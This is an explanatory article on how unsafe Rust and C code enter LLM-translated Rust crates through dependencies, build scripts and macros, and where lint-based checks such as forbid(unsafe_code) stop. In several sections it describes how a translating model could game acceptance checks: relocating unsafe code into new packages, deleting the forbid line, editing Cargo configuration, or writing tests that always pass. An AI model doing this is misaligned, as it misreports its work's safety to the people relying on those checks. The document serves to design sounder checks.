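# Unsafe code and bundled C in the dependencies of Rust crates translated from C

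## What makes a translated Rust crate safe or unsafe?

Rust is a programming language for low-level software traditionally written in C, such as operating-system kernels, browser engines and cryptographic libraries. Both languages give programmers close control over memory, but a C compiler will build a program that reads memory it shouldn't. The Rust compiler rejects such a program, or adds a check that stops it at run time, unless the programmer has marked the relevant code with the keyword `unsafe`.

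That difference is the main reason for translating old C into Rust. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (Paaßen, Giesen and Davi, 2025) reports that Microsoft attributes 70 per cent of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors. Rewriting C by hand is slow and costly, so DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, runs a programme called TRACTOR to automate the work. Most existing translation tools use large language models. But a Rust program usually also contains packages that other people published, and any unsafe code in them runs as part of the program.

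### Memory safety and undefined behaviour

A program is memory-safe if every access to memory stays inside the object concerned and happens while that object still exists. This C function adds up the `n` numbers in an array, and gets the first condition wrong:

```c
int total(const int *a, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
        sum += a[i];
    return sum;
}
```

The array has positions 0 to n − 1. The programmer typed `<=` instead of `<`, so the last pass of the loop reads position n, just past the end. C does not prevent this. The function may return a wrong total, crash, or appear to work for years. If it wrote to position n instead of reading it, it could corrupt whatever lay next in memory, and attackers exploit such writes.

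The C standard places no requirement on what the program does after such an access. This is called undefined behaviour. Google's *Undefined behavior* explains that the compiler transforms code on the assumption that certain things always hold. If a program breaks one of those assumptions, nobody can predict what the transformed code will do, and the damage may not stay near the faulty line. Rust has undefined behaviour too. *Behavior considered undefined*, in the Rust Project's reference manual, lists data races (threads using the same memory at once without coordination), pointers to memory that no longer holds the object, and invalid values, such as a boolean that is neither true nor false. It also says that undefined behaviour in a C function affects the whole program that calls it, including the Rust code.

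Safe Rust (Rust without the `unsafe` keyword) prevents all this partly at compile time and partly at run time. During compilation, the borrow checker ensures that at any moment either one reference can change an object or any number of references can read it, never both. The compiler also inserts a bounds check for each array access that it cannot verify in advance. A literal translation of `total` into safe Rust would still contain the mistake, but it would stop with an error (a panic) at position n instead of reading past the end.

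Safe Rust code can still have serious bugs. The Rust Project counts deadlocks, memory leaks, integer overflow and deleting a production database as safe. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (2026), Arvinte and Cornelius of Intel report that their tool translated a command-line program built on the Git library libgit2, about 112,000 lines of C, into Rust with no unsafe blocks. The result compiled, but its `git blame` command crashed immediately because the translated code compared two memory addresses instead of the contents stored there.

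### What only unsafe code may do

Safe Rust is too strict for some jobs. A program that talks to hardware, calls C or implements a lock has to do things that the compiler cannot verify. For these the programmer writes an `unsafe` block and takes over the responsibility. The Rust Project's *Unsafety* gives the list of what safe code may not do:

- dereference a raw pointer, that is, follow a bare memory address that carries no guarantee;
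- read or write a global variable that the program can change, or an unsafe one that lives in foreign code;
- read a field of a union, a piece of memory that may hold any one of several types;
- call an unsafe function;
- call a function that needs special processor features from one that does not enable them;
- implement an unsafe trait, a set of methods with a condition attached that the compiler cannot check;
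- declare an `extern` block, which names functions that the program expects to find in code from another language (before the 2024 edition of Rust this needed no keyword);
- apply an unsafe attribute, such as the one that fixes the name under which other languages can find a function.

Rust still checks types and borrows inside an unsafe block, as Cook, Delmas and colleagues point out in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026). The programmer is responsible only for the extra operations that the block allows.

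In code translated from C, the unsafe operation to watch for is a call to an unsafe function. Rust calls code compiled from C and other languages through its foreign function interface (FFI). C functions are unsafe to call by default because the Rust compiler cannot check what they do. A programmer can declare a particular C function `safe`, and callers then need no `unsafe` block. *Unsafe Rust*, a chapter of the Rust Project's official textbook, describes this declaration as a promise that the programmer is still responsible for keeping.

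### Safe wrappers and the rule of soundness

Programmers usually put unsafe code behind an ordinary function. Here is a small case:

```rust
pub fn first_byte(v: &[u8]) -> Option<u8> {
    if v.is_empty() {
        return None;
    }
    Some(unsafe { *v.get_unchecked(0) })
}
```

The standard library's `get_unchecked` is an unsafe function because it fetches an element without a bounds check. `first_byte` contains unsafe code, but its signature isn't marked `unsafe`, so safe code can call it. A function or crate with this kind of interface is called a safe wrapper. Paaßen and colleagues note that a programmer may therefore use unsafe code unknowingly.

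The test for an empty input makes `first_byte` acceptable. Without those three lines, the function would still compile with the same signature, but any safe program that passed it an empty array would read out of bounds. Rust programmers call a wrapper like this sound if no safe caller can trigger undefined behaviour through it, and unsound if any safe caller could, even if no existing program does.

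Under this rule, whoever writes the unsafe code is wholly responsible for keeping it safe, even when callers make mistakes. The Rust Project's *How Safe and Unsafe Interact* illustrates this with `BTreeMap`, a standard library collection that sorts its keys by an ordering the user supplies. If that ordering makes no sense, the collection may return wrong results, but its unsafe code must never access the wrong memory. Safe callers have to rely on the unsafe code being correct, because the compiler checks only that the `unsafe` keyword appears where the language requires it.

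Unsafe code has legitimate uses. The standard function `split_at_mut` splits an array into two parts that a program can then change separately. This is harmless because the parts do not overlap, but the borrow checker rejects it because it creates two mutable references to the same array. The textbook's version therefore uses a few lines of unsafe code, guarded by a check that the split falls inside the array. However, studies of known vulnerabilities, which Paaßen and colleagues summarise, found that unsafe code was involved in every memory-safety issue since the compiler's first stable release.

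### Packages, crates and the dependency graph

Rust programmers share code in packages. A package is a collection of source files with a manifest, `Cargo.toml`, which gives the package's name and version and lists the other packages it needs. Cargo, Rust's package manager, fetches those packages and whatever they need in turn, by default from the public registry crates.io, and records the exact version of each in `Cargo.lock`. A crate is the unit that the compiler compiles at one time. It can be a library, a program, a build script (a program that Cargo runs before compiling a crate), or a procedural macro (code that generates other code during compilation). One package may hold several crates. According to the Rust Project's *Glossary*, people also loosely use "crate" for a downloaded package.

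Suppose a model translates a C program for archiving log files into a Rust crate called `logpack`. Its `Cargo.toml` lists two dependencies: `squeeze`, which compresses data, and `table`, which formats reports. `table` has no dependencies, but `squeeze` depends on a fourth crate, `fastbits`, which uses unsafe code to handle individual bits at high speed. These four crates and the three links between them are the dependency graph. `fastbits` is a transitive dependency of `logpack`. It appears in `Cargo.lock` but not in `logpack`'s `Cargo.toml` or source code.

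`logpack` runs the unsafe code in `fastbits` every time it compresses a file, but someone reading the source of `logpack` would find no `unsafe`, and might find none in `squeeze` either. A programmer can add `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` to make the compiler reject unsafe code, but the line applies only to the crate that contains it. If `fastbits` used a compiled C library for speed, a reader of `logpack` would not see that either.

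### How a translation earns its score

A C-to-Rust translator built on a language model typically translates a C program piece by piece. Arvinte and Cornelius's tool gives the model one function or data structure at a time, together with the relevant Rust it has already produced. It compiles the model's output and tries again if compilation fails. Where tests exist, it combines the new Rust with the remaining C and runs the tests before moving on. DARPA's stated goal for such tools is Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce.

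Acceptance depends on automatic checks, because no one reads a hundred thousand lines of output to see whether a tool has met that goal. The checks cover whether the Rust compiles, whether it behaves like the C on a set of tests, and often how much unsafe code it contains. They can also serve as a training signal. In *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the part of the reward that depends on running the program is −1 if the translation fails to compile or passes no test, and otherwise equals the share of tests passed.

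Tests catch fewer defects than one would expect from the reported pass rates. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 translators and re-tested the released output of the eleven that had published both the C and the Rust in runnable form. All eleven had released defective translations, and their own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations.

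To measure safety, *C2RustXW* (2026) divides the number of unsafe lines by the total number of lines in the translated Rust. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports the share of output files with at least one unsafe block and the share of lines inside such blocks. Some projects aim for no unsafe code at all. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports six programs with no unsafe blocks that pass all the tests provided. These figures cover the crates the translator generated, not the ones it added as dependencies.

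### The problem

A score that counts only a crate's own code improves when unsafe work moves into a dependency, whether or not the program becomes safer. Suppose the first version of `logpack` had 10,000 lines, of which 400 (4 per cent) were unsafe compression code. The model then deletes those 400 lines and calls `squeeze` instead. The unsafe share falls to zero, but the program still handles bits in unsafe code, now in `fastbits`. This may be an improvement if careful people wrote `fastbits` and its interface is sound, or a loss if `fastbits` is an abandoned experiment. Alternatively, the model may have copied its own 400 lines unchanged into a new package behind a safe-looking function, so that only their location has changed. The score is zero in all three cases, so anyone who uses it to merge, rank or reward translations cannot tell them apart.

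Calling an existing crate does not require bad faith. A skilled Rust developer would also call an existing compression crate before rewriting one, so DARPA's goal of natural Rust and the score both favor doing so. But pressure to satisfy a check can also lead a model to pass it in a way that defeats its purpose, which is called reward hacking. Arvinte and Cornelius mention this risk in another part of their own system, where the model might write conversion functions that do nothing or tests that always pass.

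### Why some code always stays on trust

Arvinte and Cornelius state that Rust code that compiles is memory-safe and thread-safe if neither it nor any of its dependencies uses `unsafe`. No ordinary program meets this condition if it is taken literally, because the standard library contains a lot of unsafe code. *Crustify* (2026), which presents a tool for wrapping C libraries in safe Rust, names the standard lock `Mutex` and the shared pointer `Arc` as safe interfaces over unsafe implementations. Even `wrapping_shl`, which only shifts the bits of an integer, contains an unsafe block. A program that opens a file also has to make a system call, which ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists among the risky actions for which Rust provides the `unsafe` keyword.

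So every policy has a trusted base, which is code assumed to be correct without being checked. At a minimum, this includes the standard library and the compiler. Paaßen and colleagues put the compiler's toolchain alone at well over 10 million lines in several languages. Cook and colleagues count about 34,000 functions in the standard library, of which roughly 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 are safe functions that use unsafe code internally.

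Assuming that all this is correct is reasonable but carries some risk. Developers have reported more than 74 soundness bugs in the standard library over the past three years. Cook and colleagues are running a large campaign to verify the library with machine-checked proofs. Their automatic tool has verified 11,970 functions, but 10,194 of these are safe functions with no unsafe code of their own. The tool has verified only 806 of the 7,500 or so unsafe functions, and it does not check for data races or for violations of Rust's rules on overlapping references. For most of the unsafe code in the standard library, the evidence of correctness is still review, testing and very wide use.

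The Rust Project defends this kind of reliance when it explains why `BTreeMap` may depend on Rust's built-in integers and arrays but not on a user-supplied ordering function. The integers and arrays have one specific implementation, the same people maintain them, and any fault in them affects everyone. That is a good argument for including the standard library in the trusted base, and a translator could hardly leave it out anyway. The argument is weaker for code further removed from the standard library. A popular compression crate has other users who would notice a fault, and perhaps a maintainer who reviews changes, but a package that a model has just created to hold its own unsafe code has neither.

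## What does forbid(unsafe_code) check, and where does it stop?

Developers who want a translation free of unsafe Rust can start by putting `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of the crate. This line sets the level of the `unsafe_code` lint, a compiler check that programmers can turn off, leave as a warning or raise to an error. The lint is off by default and checks one crate at a time.

### What the lint reports

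According to the Rust Project's lint listing, unsafe blocks and three attributes trigger the `unsafe_code` lint. `no_mangle` keeps a function's plain name in the compiled output so that C code can find it, `export_name` gives it another name, and `link_section` puts a function or variable in a chosen part of the executable. These attributes can do damage without any pointers. For example, if two libraries export the same name, Rust can't guarantee what the linker will do. The compiler's test for the lint, in Debian's *lint-unsafe-code.rs*, also requires an error for a function or method declared `unsafe`, an unsafe trait, and an implementation of one.

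The rule on attributes matters for projects that replace a C library one function at a time, because they have to export each new Rust function under its old C name so that the remaining C can still call it. The crate that contains these exports cannot forbid `unsafe_code`. A translator can put the exports in a separate thin crate and forbid unsafe code in the rest of the project.

The lint's coverage also depends on the compiler version. Before version 1.98, the lint didn't report `naked`, which marks a function whose body is only assembly, because compiler developers listed the relevant attributes by hand and their list lacked it. *Move logic for emitting UNSAFE_CODE for unsafe attributes to attr parsing* (JonathanBrouwer, 2026) extended the lint to every attribute that Rust classes as unsafe. The change entered the compiler on 13 June 2026.

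Rust uses the `unsafe` keyword for two purposes, and the lint reports both. By writing an `unsafe` block, the programmer asserts that the conditions for an unsafe operation have been met. Marking a function `unsafe fn` requires its callers to meet conditions, even if its body does nothing dangerous. In January 2026 Rust's language team discussed whether the lint should cover the second use, but reached no decision.

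Declarations of C functions are a special case. Before the 2024 edition, a programmer could write `extern "C" { fn compress(); }` without the `unsafe` keyword, and the lint ignores such a block. It reports the unsafe block that the program needs in order to call `compress`. In the 2024 edition the declaration must begin with `unsafe extern`, and the lint reports that too. Marking a function inside the block as `safe` removes the keyword from the calls but not from the declaration, so a crate that forbids unsafe code still can't contain it. Another crate can:

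```rust
// in a separate crate, squeeze-sys
unsafe extern "C" {
    pub safe fn squeeze_version() -> u32;
}
```

`logpack` may now forbid unsafe code and call `squeeze_sys::squeeze_version()` directly. The call runs compiled C, and no `unsafe` appears in `logpack`.

A few known compiler bugs also let safe code break memory safety without using anything the lint checks for. The best known, which dates from 2015, lets a program extend a reference's lifetime beyond that of the data it points to.

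### Deny, forbid and the cap

Rust's *Lint Levels* describes four ordinary levels. The compiler ignores a violation at `allow`, prints a message at `warn`, and stops with an error at `deny` and `forbid`. If a crate sets `unsafe_code` to `deny`, `#[allow(unsafe_code)]` on any module or function in it overrides the setting there, but under `forbid` that attribute is itself an error.

A translating model that can edit every file can delete the `forbid` line. The acceptance check therefore has to confirm that the line is still there or pass the compiler flag `-F unsafe_code`, which no attribute in the source can override.

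The `--cap-lints` flag sets a maximum level for all lints, and it overrides both the `forbid` attribute and `-F`. With `--cap-lints warn`, forbidden code produces only a warning, and with `--cap-lints allow` it produces nothing. The one exception is the `force-warn` level, which users can set only by a flag and which produces a warning whatever the cap.

### One package, several crates

A package usually contains more crates than its author thinks of. The library is one, each program is another, and so are each file of integration tests and the build script. The compiler starts each of them from its own root file, and an attribute at the top of one root file has no effect on the others. Suppose the model lays out `logpack` like this:

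```text
logpack/
  Cargo.toml
  build.rs             build script: a separate crate
  src/
    lib.rs             #![forbid(unsafe_code)]
    header.rs          module of the library: covered
    main.rs            program: a separate crate
  tests/
    roundtrip.rs       test: a separate crate
```

The library can't contain unsafe code, because `header.rs` belongs to the crate whose root is `lib.rs`. But `main.rs` could contain this:

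```rust
fn main() {
    let header = [0u8; 4];
    let version = unsafe { *header.as_ptr().add(9) };
    println!("{version}");
}
```

The program reads six bytes past the last element of a four-byte array, and the package still compiles. A check that looks only for the `forbid` line in `lib.rs` would record the package as safe. Unsafe code in a test or a build script matters less to people who run the finished program, since neither becomes part of it, although a build script can bring compiled C into the build.

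Cargo's `lints` table closes this particular gap. In the proposal that introduced it, Rust's *manifest-lint* (2023), one of the reasons given is that attributes don't scale to a package with benchmarks, examples and tests. The author writes two lines in `Cargo.toml`:

```toml
[lints.rust]
unsafe_code = "forbid"
```

Cargo passes the `[lints]` settings to the compiler as a flag for every crate in the package, so the `main.rs` above no longer compiles. A workspace (a group of packages that Cargo builds together) can have one shared lint table, but each member has to opt in with `workspace = true` under its own `[lints]`. If a model adds a member without that line, the shared rule doesn't apply to that member.

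The choice of `forbid` over `deny` also matters in the lints table. Cargo's tests for the table, which Rust Digger's *lints table* reproduces, set `unsafe_code` to `deny` and then override it in four ways: an `allow` attribute in the source, the environment variable `RUSTFLAGS`, a build profile, and a configuration file in the project's `.cargo` folder. In each test, a function containing an unsafe block passes. Changing `deny` to `forbid` stops all four from lowering the level, though a lint cap in `RUSTFLAGS` would still silence the lint. An acceptance check should therefore control the environment and configuration files as well as the manifest.

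According to the proposal, the table applies only to the package that defines it and not to that package's dependencies, "local or not". If the model moves its 400 lines of unsafe compression code into a new package in a neighboring folder, `logpack` can keep its `forbid` setting and call the new package.

### One flag, three kinds of dependency

Since a compiler flag outranks the source, a global flag looks like the obvious remedy. `RUSTFLAGS` adds flags to Cargo's calls to the compiler, including those for dependencies:

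```text
RUSTFLAGS="-F unsafe_code" cargo build
```

Suppose `logpack` uses three crates that contain unsafe code. The model has put its own compression code in `logpack-raw`, a folder beside `logpack`. `fastbits` comes from crates.io as a dependency of `squeeze`. `table` comes from a Git repository, and this version contains an unsafe block. Cargo passes `-F unsafe_code` for all three, but it also caps lint levels for `fastbits` and `table`.

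| Crate | Source | Cap that Cargo adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `logpack-raw` | local folder | none | the compiler reports an error and the build fails |
| `fastbits` | crates.io | `--cap-lints allow` | compiles without a message |
| `table` | Git repository | `--cap-lints allow` | compiles without a message |

The flag catches unsafe code in the local crate but misses it in the two crates that the project downloaded. If the model published `logpack-raw` to a Git repository and made the project depend on that copy, the same code would pass.

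This rule has confused programmers. In *Improve documentation on cap-lints*, behnam (2018) reported that a lint error in a local library had stopped him from building an application that used it, although the documentation said that Cargo silenced lints in dependencies. The same compiler command succeeded when he ran it by hand with the cap added. A Cargo contributor, ehuss, explained that Cargo caps lints only for non-local dependencies, because the programmer is probably working on any crate in a local folder. The build system Meson also adds the cap to the Cargo packages it downloads, according to QEMU's *`--cap-lints allow` used for Cargo subprojects*.

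The cap exists because compiler developers add and change lints in most releases, and without it a new lint could break thousands of projects through dependencies that the projects' authors can't edit. But Rust's *RFC 1193*, which proposed the cap, acknowledged that some crates might rely on lints for memory safety.

The cap also overrides a dependency's own `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`. If the source of `squeeze` on crates.io began with that line but contained an unsafe block, Cargo would still build it as a dependency of `logpack`. Its author would normally have noticed the block, because the lint works in the author's own copy. But anyone who builds `logpack` is trusting that the author compiled the published version with the lint in force, as is anyone who relies on a tool that treats the attribute as proof of safety.

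Two options make the compiler warn about unsafe code in downloaded crates. Cargo's `-vv` option raises the cap from `allow` to `warn`, so the command above prints a warning for `fastbits` and for `table`. The `--force-warn unsafe_code` option ignores the cap. Neither option stops the build, so an acceptance check would have to search the compiler's output for the warnings and decide what to do about them.

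### Unsafe code from macros

Macros make the boundary between crates harder to draw, because one crate supplies the code and another compiles it. If a crate defines a macro that contains an unsafe block and then uses that macro, the lint reports the block. In the compiler's test file, a single use of such a macro should produce five errors.

Macros from other crates work differently. The compiler normally discards a lint report about code that came from another crate's macro, since the user can't fix that code. A lint is exempt only if its declaration carries the flag `report_in_external_macro`. The lint for deprecated functions has this flag in an older version of the compiler source that Rust Digger reproduces. `unsafe_code` does not have it. Two crates can therefore both forbid unsafe code and still produce an unsafe program:

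```rust
// rawtools/src/lib.rs
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]

#[macro_export]
macro_rules! peek {
    ($p:expr) => { unsafe { *$p } };
}
```

```rust
// logpack/src/main.rs
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]

fn main() {
    let p = 16 as *const u8;
    println!("{}", rawtools::peek!(p));
}
```

The lint finds nothing in `rawtools`, because it examines code after macro expansion and `rawtools` never uses its own macro. In `logpack` the macro expands to an unsafe block, but the compiler discards the lint's report. The program then tries to read memory at address 16, which crashes it on most systems. Forbidding unsafe code in every crate of the dependency graph would not catch this either. Clippy, Rust's separate lint tool, has a check for macros that place the caller's expression inside an unsafe block. The check's documentation, which Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.MACRO_METAVARS_IN_UNSAFE* copies, warns that these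 macros permit unsafe operations "in seemingly safe code".

The lint may or may not report unsafe code generated by a procedural macro, depending on the source location that the macro attaches to each piece of code. If the location is in the user's file, the compiler treats that piece as the user's code and the lint reports it. Cargo's lint cap doesn't suppress the report, because the generated code is part of the user's crate. In behnam's thread, ehuss described a procedural macro's code as subject to the lint settings of the crate that uses the macro.

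The macro in the linkme library, for example, does trigger the lint. The library lets parts of a program register themselves in a shared list when the linker assembles the executable, and its macro generates a `link_section` attribute to do this. In *forbid means forbid, until linkme needs a word*, the developer of rust-tool-base writes that no file using the macro can be under `forbid`. This is consistent with the compiler's current source, where the attribute checker raises the lint for every unsafe attribute, including those that macros generate. The report presumably gets past the later filter because of the locations that linkme's macro attaches, though the developer doesn't discuss this in the post.

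That developer sets the workspace to `deny`, raises most crates to `forbid`, and writes `#![allow(unsafe_code)]` with a reason in the few files that need it. The compiler rejects an `allow` under a `forbid`, so any crate containing one of those files has to stay at `deny`. An acceptance check that requires `forbid` everywhere would reject this project because of a macro that its developer considers harmless. If the check accepts `deny`, it also has to find the `allow` lines and inspect the code they cover.

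The lint ignores unsafe code that a standard library macro inserts at the point of use if the macro is marked with `allow_internal_unsafe`. Ordinary crates can't use this attribute on a stable compiler. In an old compiler test in the source tree of Fuchsia, Google's operating system, the compiler rejects the attribute because it "side-steps the unsafe_code lint". Even on an experimental compiler, a crate that forbids unsafe code can't define such a macro. The test for this, Debian's *lint-forbid-internal-unsafe.rs*, defines a macro named `evil!` that wraps any expression in an unsafe block, and uses it to read from a null pointer. The compiler reports an error at the macro's definition but only a warning about the null pointer.

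### Proposals for a rule over the whole graph

Rust users have asked for a ban on unsafe code that covers dependencies since at least July 2017, when one published *[Pre-RFC] Cargo Safety Rails* (2017). Under this proposal, a project would label each dependency in `Cargo.toml` as trusted, untrusted or neither. Cargo would compile every untrusted crate, and everything that crate depended on, with `-F unsafe_code`. Only the top-level project could grant trust, though a trusted dependency could restrict its own dependencies further.

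The proposal assumed that `-F` works on dependencies and said that a user could already forbid unsafe code everywhere through an environment variable. Rust's cap on lints, adopted two years earlier, prevents this for any crate from a registry. For the proposal to work, Cargo would have had to lift the cap for this lint.

Much of the discussion concerned indirect dependencies. One participant, mbrubeck, gave the example of `csv-core`, which had no unsafe code but depended on `memchr`, which did. A user might want to forbid unsafe code in `csv-core` but permit it in `memchr`. Under the original design, the user would have to list `memchr` as a direct dependency just to mark it trusted, and then keep its version and features matched to those `csv-core` used. If the dependency graph contained two incompatible versions of one crate, the user couldn't list both. Other participants suggested a separate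 list of crate names permitted to use unsafe code, wherever in the graph they appeared.

A participant who had worked with Safe Haskell, a similar system for Haskell, supported the idea but described how people had got round that system. Package authors were slow to declare their packages trustworthy, so his research group wrapped those packages in tiny new ones and declared the new ones trustworthy. He concluded that the end user should decide whom to trust. A model that could both create packages and edit the list of exemptions could use the same workaround.

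Some opponents worried about the effect on library authors. One, kornel, expected that authors would avoid unsafe code even where it made sense, making programs slower and interfaces clumsier. Another said that a small update which added unsafe code for speed would break every project that had banned it, and that authors would respond by splitting `foo` into `foo` and `foo_unsafe_parts`. One critic in *[Pre-RFC] Cargo Safety Rails* called the idea "security theatre". He argued that most unsafe code is small and harmless, that people using a crate are poorly equipped to judge it, and that they would have to judge it again after every update. He preferred audits and formal proofs. Supporters answered that the feature would be optional, and that careless use of unsafe code for speed had already caused a buffer overflow in a base64 library.

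Cargo still has no such rule, but Chromium enforces one in its build system. *Including unsafe Rust Code* explains that a Rust library there can't contain unsafe code unless its build file sets `allow_unsafe = true`. For libraries without that line, the build system passes `-F unsafe_code` to the compiler.

Chromium's developers then ran into the same conflict with the cap, because they wanted to silence ordinary warnings in third-party crates but keep the ban on unsafe code. In *No way to suppress all third-party crate warnings except a few selected*, anforowicz tested this with three small crates on a compiler from June 2025. One had a badly formatted function name, another had the same fault and also denied all warnings, and the third contained an unsafe block. When anforowicz turned warnings off without a cap, the compiler rejected the unsafe block but still reported a problem in the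 crate that denied warnings. With the cap, it silently accepted all three crates, including the unsafe one. anforowicz asked whether `-F` should override the cap, but the compiler's documentation still gives the cap priority.

Until that changes, a project that uses Cargo can ban unsafe code throughout its dependency graph by putting a small wrapper program between Cargo and the compiler. One Rust user's prototype inserted `--cap-lints=forbid` before Cargo's own arguments and combined it with `-F unsafe_code`, so the ban also applied to downloaded crates. The prototype couldn't exempt individual crates, but a fuller version could do so by checking the crate name that Cargo passes to the compiler against a list. Raising the cap also brings back every other lint, so a dependency that denies warnings may stop the build because of a badly formatted name.

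## How does C code enter a build whose Rust source has none?

Any ban on unsafe Rust that covers dependencies needs exemptions, because some low-level crates can't work without unsafe code. A crate exempted for one unsafe call may be calling a large C library. The `unsafe_code` lint reports the call but doesn't check the C. It also doesn't flag a build script for compiling C, because starting another program is safe in Rust.

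### From a safe function to a C library

Rust programmers usually split access to a C library between two packages. The lower one, whose name by convention ends in `-sys`, links the library and declares its functions. The upper one depends on it and provides a safe interface. Rust's *Build Scripts* gives the example of `git2`, which depends on `libgit2-sys`. kornel.ski's *rust sys crate*, a guide to writing `-sys` packages, describes a longer chain, in which an image program depends on `png-rs`, which depends on `libpng-sys`, which depends on `libz-sys`. The program's author lists only `png-rs` as a dependency, but the build includes two C libraries.

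Rust's *Build Script Examples* builds a simplified `libz-sys`, the package for the compression library zlib. Its manifest includes these lines:

```toml
[package]
name = "libz-sys"
links = "z"

[build-dependencies]
pkg-config = "0.3.16"
```

The `links` key declares that the package links to the native library libz. A package with this key must have a build script, and that script arranges the linking. The key alone doesn't make Cargo find or link the library. Cargo uses it to reject a dependency graph in which two packages link the same library, which could define the same C functions twice, and to pass settings from one build script to another.

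The build script can have dependencies of its own, listed under `build-dependencies`, which the package itself can't use unless it lists them again. Here the script needs only one call:

```rust
fn main() {
    pkg_config::probe_library("zlib").expect("zlib not found");
}
```

The `pkg-config` utility looks up where a machine keeps its C libraries. The Rust crate of the same name runs the utility and prints the result in a form that Cargo understands. If the machine has zlib, the output includes these lines:

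```text
cargo::rustc-link-search=native=/usr/lib
cargo::rustc-link-lib=z
```

Cargo treats each line that begins with `cargo::` as an instruction. The first line adds a folder to the library search path, and the second links libz. Cargo hides this output during a normal build, but it saves a copy in the build folder and prints the output if the developer adds `-vv`.

The Rust code also needs a declaration for each C function that it calls:

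```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    pub fn crc32(start: c_ulong, data: *const u8, length: c_uint) -> c_ulong;
}
```

For a large library, authors usually generate the declarations with a tool called bindgen, which reads the C header files. They can run it in the build script, or run it once and publish the result. A declaration contains only names and types. It doesn't record how many bytes the function reads, or who has to free any memory that it returns. The author of the upper package has to work these things out and write a safe wrapper that respects them:

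```rust
pub fn checksum(data: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    let len = c_uint::try_from(data.len()).expect("input too long");
    unsafe { libz_sys::crc32(0, data.as_ptr(), len) as u32 }
}
```

The crate `logpack` can now call `checksum(&bytes)` while still forbidding unsafe code. A safe caller can't pass a wrong length, because the wrapper takes the length from the array. But if zlib's `crc32` had a bug that made it read past the end of the array, no check in Rust would stop it.

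Mistakes in wrappers are common. *Crustify* cites a study by McCormack and colleagues, who found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 Rust libraries that call foreign functions. An easy mistake is to put an object that C allocated into a `Box`, Rust's ordinary owning pointer. Rust then frees the object with its own allocator instead of the C library's cleanup function. The three community-maintained wrappers that *Crustify* examined, for libgit2 and the video library ffmpeg, run their tests and lints automatically, but none runs a tool that detects memory errors across the boundary between Rust and C.

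### Where the compiled code comes from

The simplified `libz-sys` uses a copy of zlib already on the machine. A package can also include its own C source, include precompiled code, or load a library at run time.

Rust's documentation shows the first of these with a package that contains a small file, `hello.c`. The build script runs the C compiler `gcc` to turn `hello.c` into an object file, then runs `ar` to pack the object file into an archive, `libhello.a`. It prints the archive's folder and the line `cargo::rustc-link-lib=static=hello`, and the compiled C becomes part of the executable. Most authors use the `cc` crate instead, which chooses a suitable compiler for the platform and prints the linking instructions itself:

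```rust
fn main() {
    cc::Build::new().file("src/hello.c").compile("hello");
}
```

If the C library has its own build system based on CMake, the `cmake` crate can run that.

The version that runs `gcc` directly is harder to spot from the dependency graph. It has no `links` key, because Cargo doesn't require one for linking, and no dependency on `cc`. Looking for a file called `build.rs` isn't reliable either, since the manifest can give the build script another name.

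When a package uses a shared library from the machine, the operating system loads the C code when the program starts, so that code is in neither the package nor the executable. The library's version can differ between machines, which can change which Rust code Cargo compiles. For example, the build script of `openssl-sys` detects the installed version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, and passes it to the build script of `openssl`. That script then enables the functions that the version supports, so SHA-3 hashing is available only with OpenSSL 1.1.1 or later. The finished program may also fail on a machine with different libraries. A crate can also link a library on the machine without a build script, by putting a `#[link]` attribute on the block that declares the C functions.

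A package with a prebuilt archive needs no C compiler. Its build script prints the archive's folder and name, and the linker adds the archive's contents to the program. Even if the author also publishes the C source, a reviewer can't assume that the archive was built from it. The published package of the cryptographic library `ring` includes preassembled object files for some Windows machines.

A project can also supply a prebuilt library through Cargo's configuration:

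```toml
# .cargo/config.toml
[target.x86_64-unknown-linux-gnu.z]
rustc-link-lib = ["z"]
rustc-link-search = ["/opt/prebuilt"]
```

According to Rust's documentation, Cargo then uses these settings instead of compiling and running the build script of the package with `links = "z"`. Distributors can use this to provide a library they have already tested. But a model that can edit the configuration file could also substitute its own library without changing any Rust source, the manifest or the lock file.

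A program that loads a library at run time gives the operating system a file name, looks up a function by name in that file, and calls the address it gets back. On Linux it does this with `dlopen` and `dlsym`, and the `libloading` crate provides a Rust interface to them. The build needs no linking instruction for the library, and the file doesn't have to exist on the build machine. Rust requires unsafe code to load a library and call its functions this way, but a dependency can put that code behind a safe wrapper. With its default features, bindgen loads libclang, a library from the Clang C compiler, to read header files.

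### flate2's choice of compression library

The real crate `flate2` could do the job of the invented `squeeze` in `logpack`. It reads and writes gzip, zlib and raw DEFLATE data, and it leaves the compression itself to one of several other libraries. The choice depends on Cargo features, which are named options that turn on extra code or optional dependencies. Crichton and Triplett, in *flate2 1.1.9*, define the features in the manifest, which includes these lines:

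```toml
[features]
default = ["rust_backend"]
rust_backend = ["miniz_oxide", "any_impl"]
zlib = ["any_c_zlib", "libz-sys", "dep:crc32fast"]

[dependencies.libz-sys]
version = "1.1.20"
optional = true
default-features = false
```

The manifest also contains `build = false`, so `flate2` has no build script. Any C arrives through another package. Lib.rs' *Cargo Features*, a page on a Rust package directory, describes what each feature selects:

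| Feature of `flate2` | Library that does the compression | Language |
|---|---|---|
| `rust_backend` (default) | miniz_oxide | safe Rust |
| `zlib-rs` | zlib-rs | Rust with some unsafe code |
| `zlib` | zlib, through `libz-sys` | C |
| `zlib-ng` | zlib-ng, a faster relative of zlib, through `libz-ng-sys` | C |
| `zlib-ng-compat` | zlib-ng, through `libz-sys` | C |
| `cloudflare_zlib` | Cloudflare's version of zlib | C |

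The default was still miniz_oxide in Docs.rs' *flate2 1.1.10*, the documentation of the next release. If `logpack` depends on `flate2 = "1.1.9"` with no further settings, the dependency tree is:

```text
logpack
└── flate2
    ├── crc32fast
    └── miniz_oxide
        ├── adler2
        └── simd-adler32
```

flate2's default build compiles no C and, according to Docs.rs' *Crate flate2*, "only uses safe Rust". That describes miniz_oxide's own source, but the build also includes `crc32fast` and `simd-adler32`, which use unsafe code to calculate checksums with special processor instructions.

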